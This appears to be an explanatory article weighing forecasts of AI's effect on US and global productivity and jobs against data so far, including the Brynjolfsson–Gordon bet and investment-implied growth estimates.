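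The Danish comparison is the strongest evidence against a large effect on jobs so far. But its results may not apply to the United States, and firms can cut hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. Even a 19% fall in employment for one age group within a few occupations would barely affect national productivity.

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 company executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of firms reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a point a year. That is in the middle of the economists' forecasts and seven times Acemoglu's, although it is unclear how well executives can predict the effects of new software.

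### The bet on the 2020s

Brynjolfsson has a public bet with Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University who thinks later inventions can't raise growth as much as the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries did. Brynjolfsson wins if US nonfarm labour productivity grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 through 2029.

He is ahead. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the last quarter of 2019, according to The Tribune. With a little over three years left, he wins if it grows by more than about 1% a year. It grew by 1.5% a year even in the weak years from 2007 to 2019.

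Brynjolfsson's lead in the bet depends heavily on the pandemic. Judging by the annual figures, productivity rose by a little over 5% in 2020, when lockdowns closed many restaurants and shops, where output per hour is low. From 2021 to 2025 it grew by only about 1.6% a year, too slow to win the bet, though that average includes 2022, when some of the pandemic gain disappeared. Brynjolfsson will probably win, but that won't show whether AI was the reason.

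### How the forecasts have done

Acemoglu's forecast is probably too low. His inputs are based on AI systems that newer ones have surpassed, and in 2024 workers already reported time savings larger than the total gain he forecast for ten years. But productivity figures can't confirm or refute his estimate of 0.07 points a year, now or at the end of his decade.

The middle forecasts, from about 0.25 to 0.6 points, fit the data, but so does an effect of zero. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points is the only one in the table clearly above anything measured so far, because labour productivity growth from 2023 to 2025 exceeded its earlier average by only one point, from all causes. Goldman Sachs counts its ten years from wide adoption, though, so it can reasonably say that they have hardly begun.

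Wall Street economists forecast US GDP growth of 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027, down from an expected 2.6% in 2026, because AI investment is likely to grow more slowly (*Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*, The Business Times, 2026). Bank of America's economists warn that a collapse in AI spending would raise the risk of a recession, which would hide any productivity gains for a while. Goldman Sachs's chief US economist, David Mericle, doesn't expect job losses from AI to speed up until at least 2028. The growth forecasts are close to the 2.5% a year that the median economist in the FRI survey forecast for 2025 to 2029, but assuming that growth would continue as usual would have done about as well.

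In a *Financial Times* survey of 94 economists, 54% thought that AI would significantly raise growth and productivity in many or nearly all G20 countries within ten years, according to udn's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*, a Taiwanese news report. The same report cites World Bank figures in which global productivity growth fell from 1.4% a year in the 2000s to 1.1% in the 2010s, and would be about 0.8% in this decade without a major new technology. If AI added 0.3 points a year, growth would only return to its pace in the 2010s.

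It is too early to judge the insiders' forecasts of double-digit growth. Dario Amodei's has no firm date, Leopold Aschenbrenner's runs until 2034, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted by OODA Loop, was writing about the 2030s. In Epoch AI's model, growth reaches 20% when AI does 30% of tasks, but AI does less than 2% of the economy's work so far. Growth of 2.6% in 2026 therefore neither contradicts nor supports these forecasts.

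Some forecasts can be checked sooner. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter calculate that a productivity boom would have to add between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP growth in total by 2030 to justify what technology companies are spending. The estimate assumes the companies are right, and they could be wrong, as telecoms companies were when they laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. If 2027 brings no extra growth, reaching the bottom of the range by the end of 2030 would take about 1.6 extra points a year, which AI could plausibly provide and statisticians could still miss. Reaching the top would take about 16 extra points a year, which would be obvious within a few quarters.
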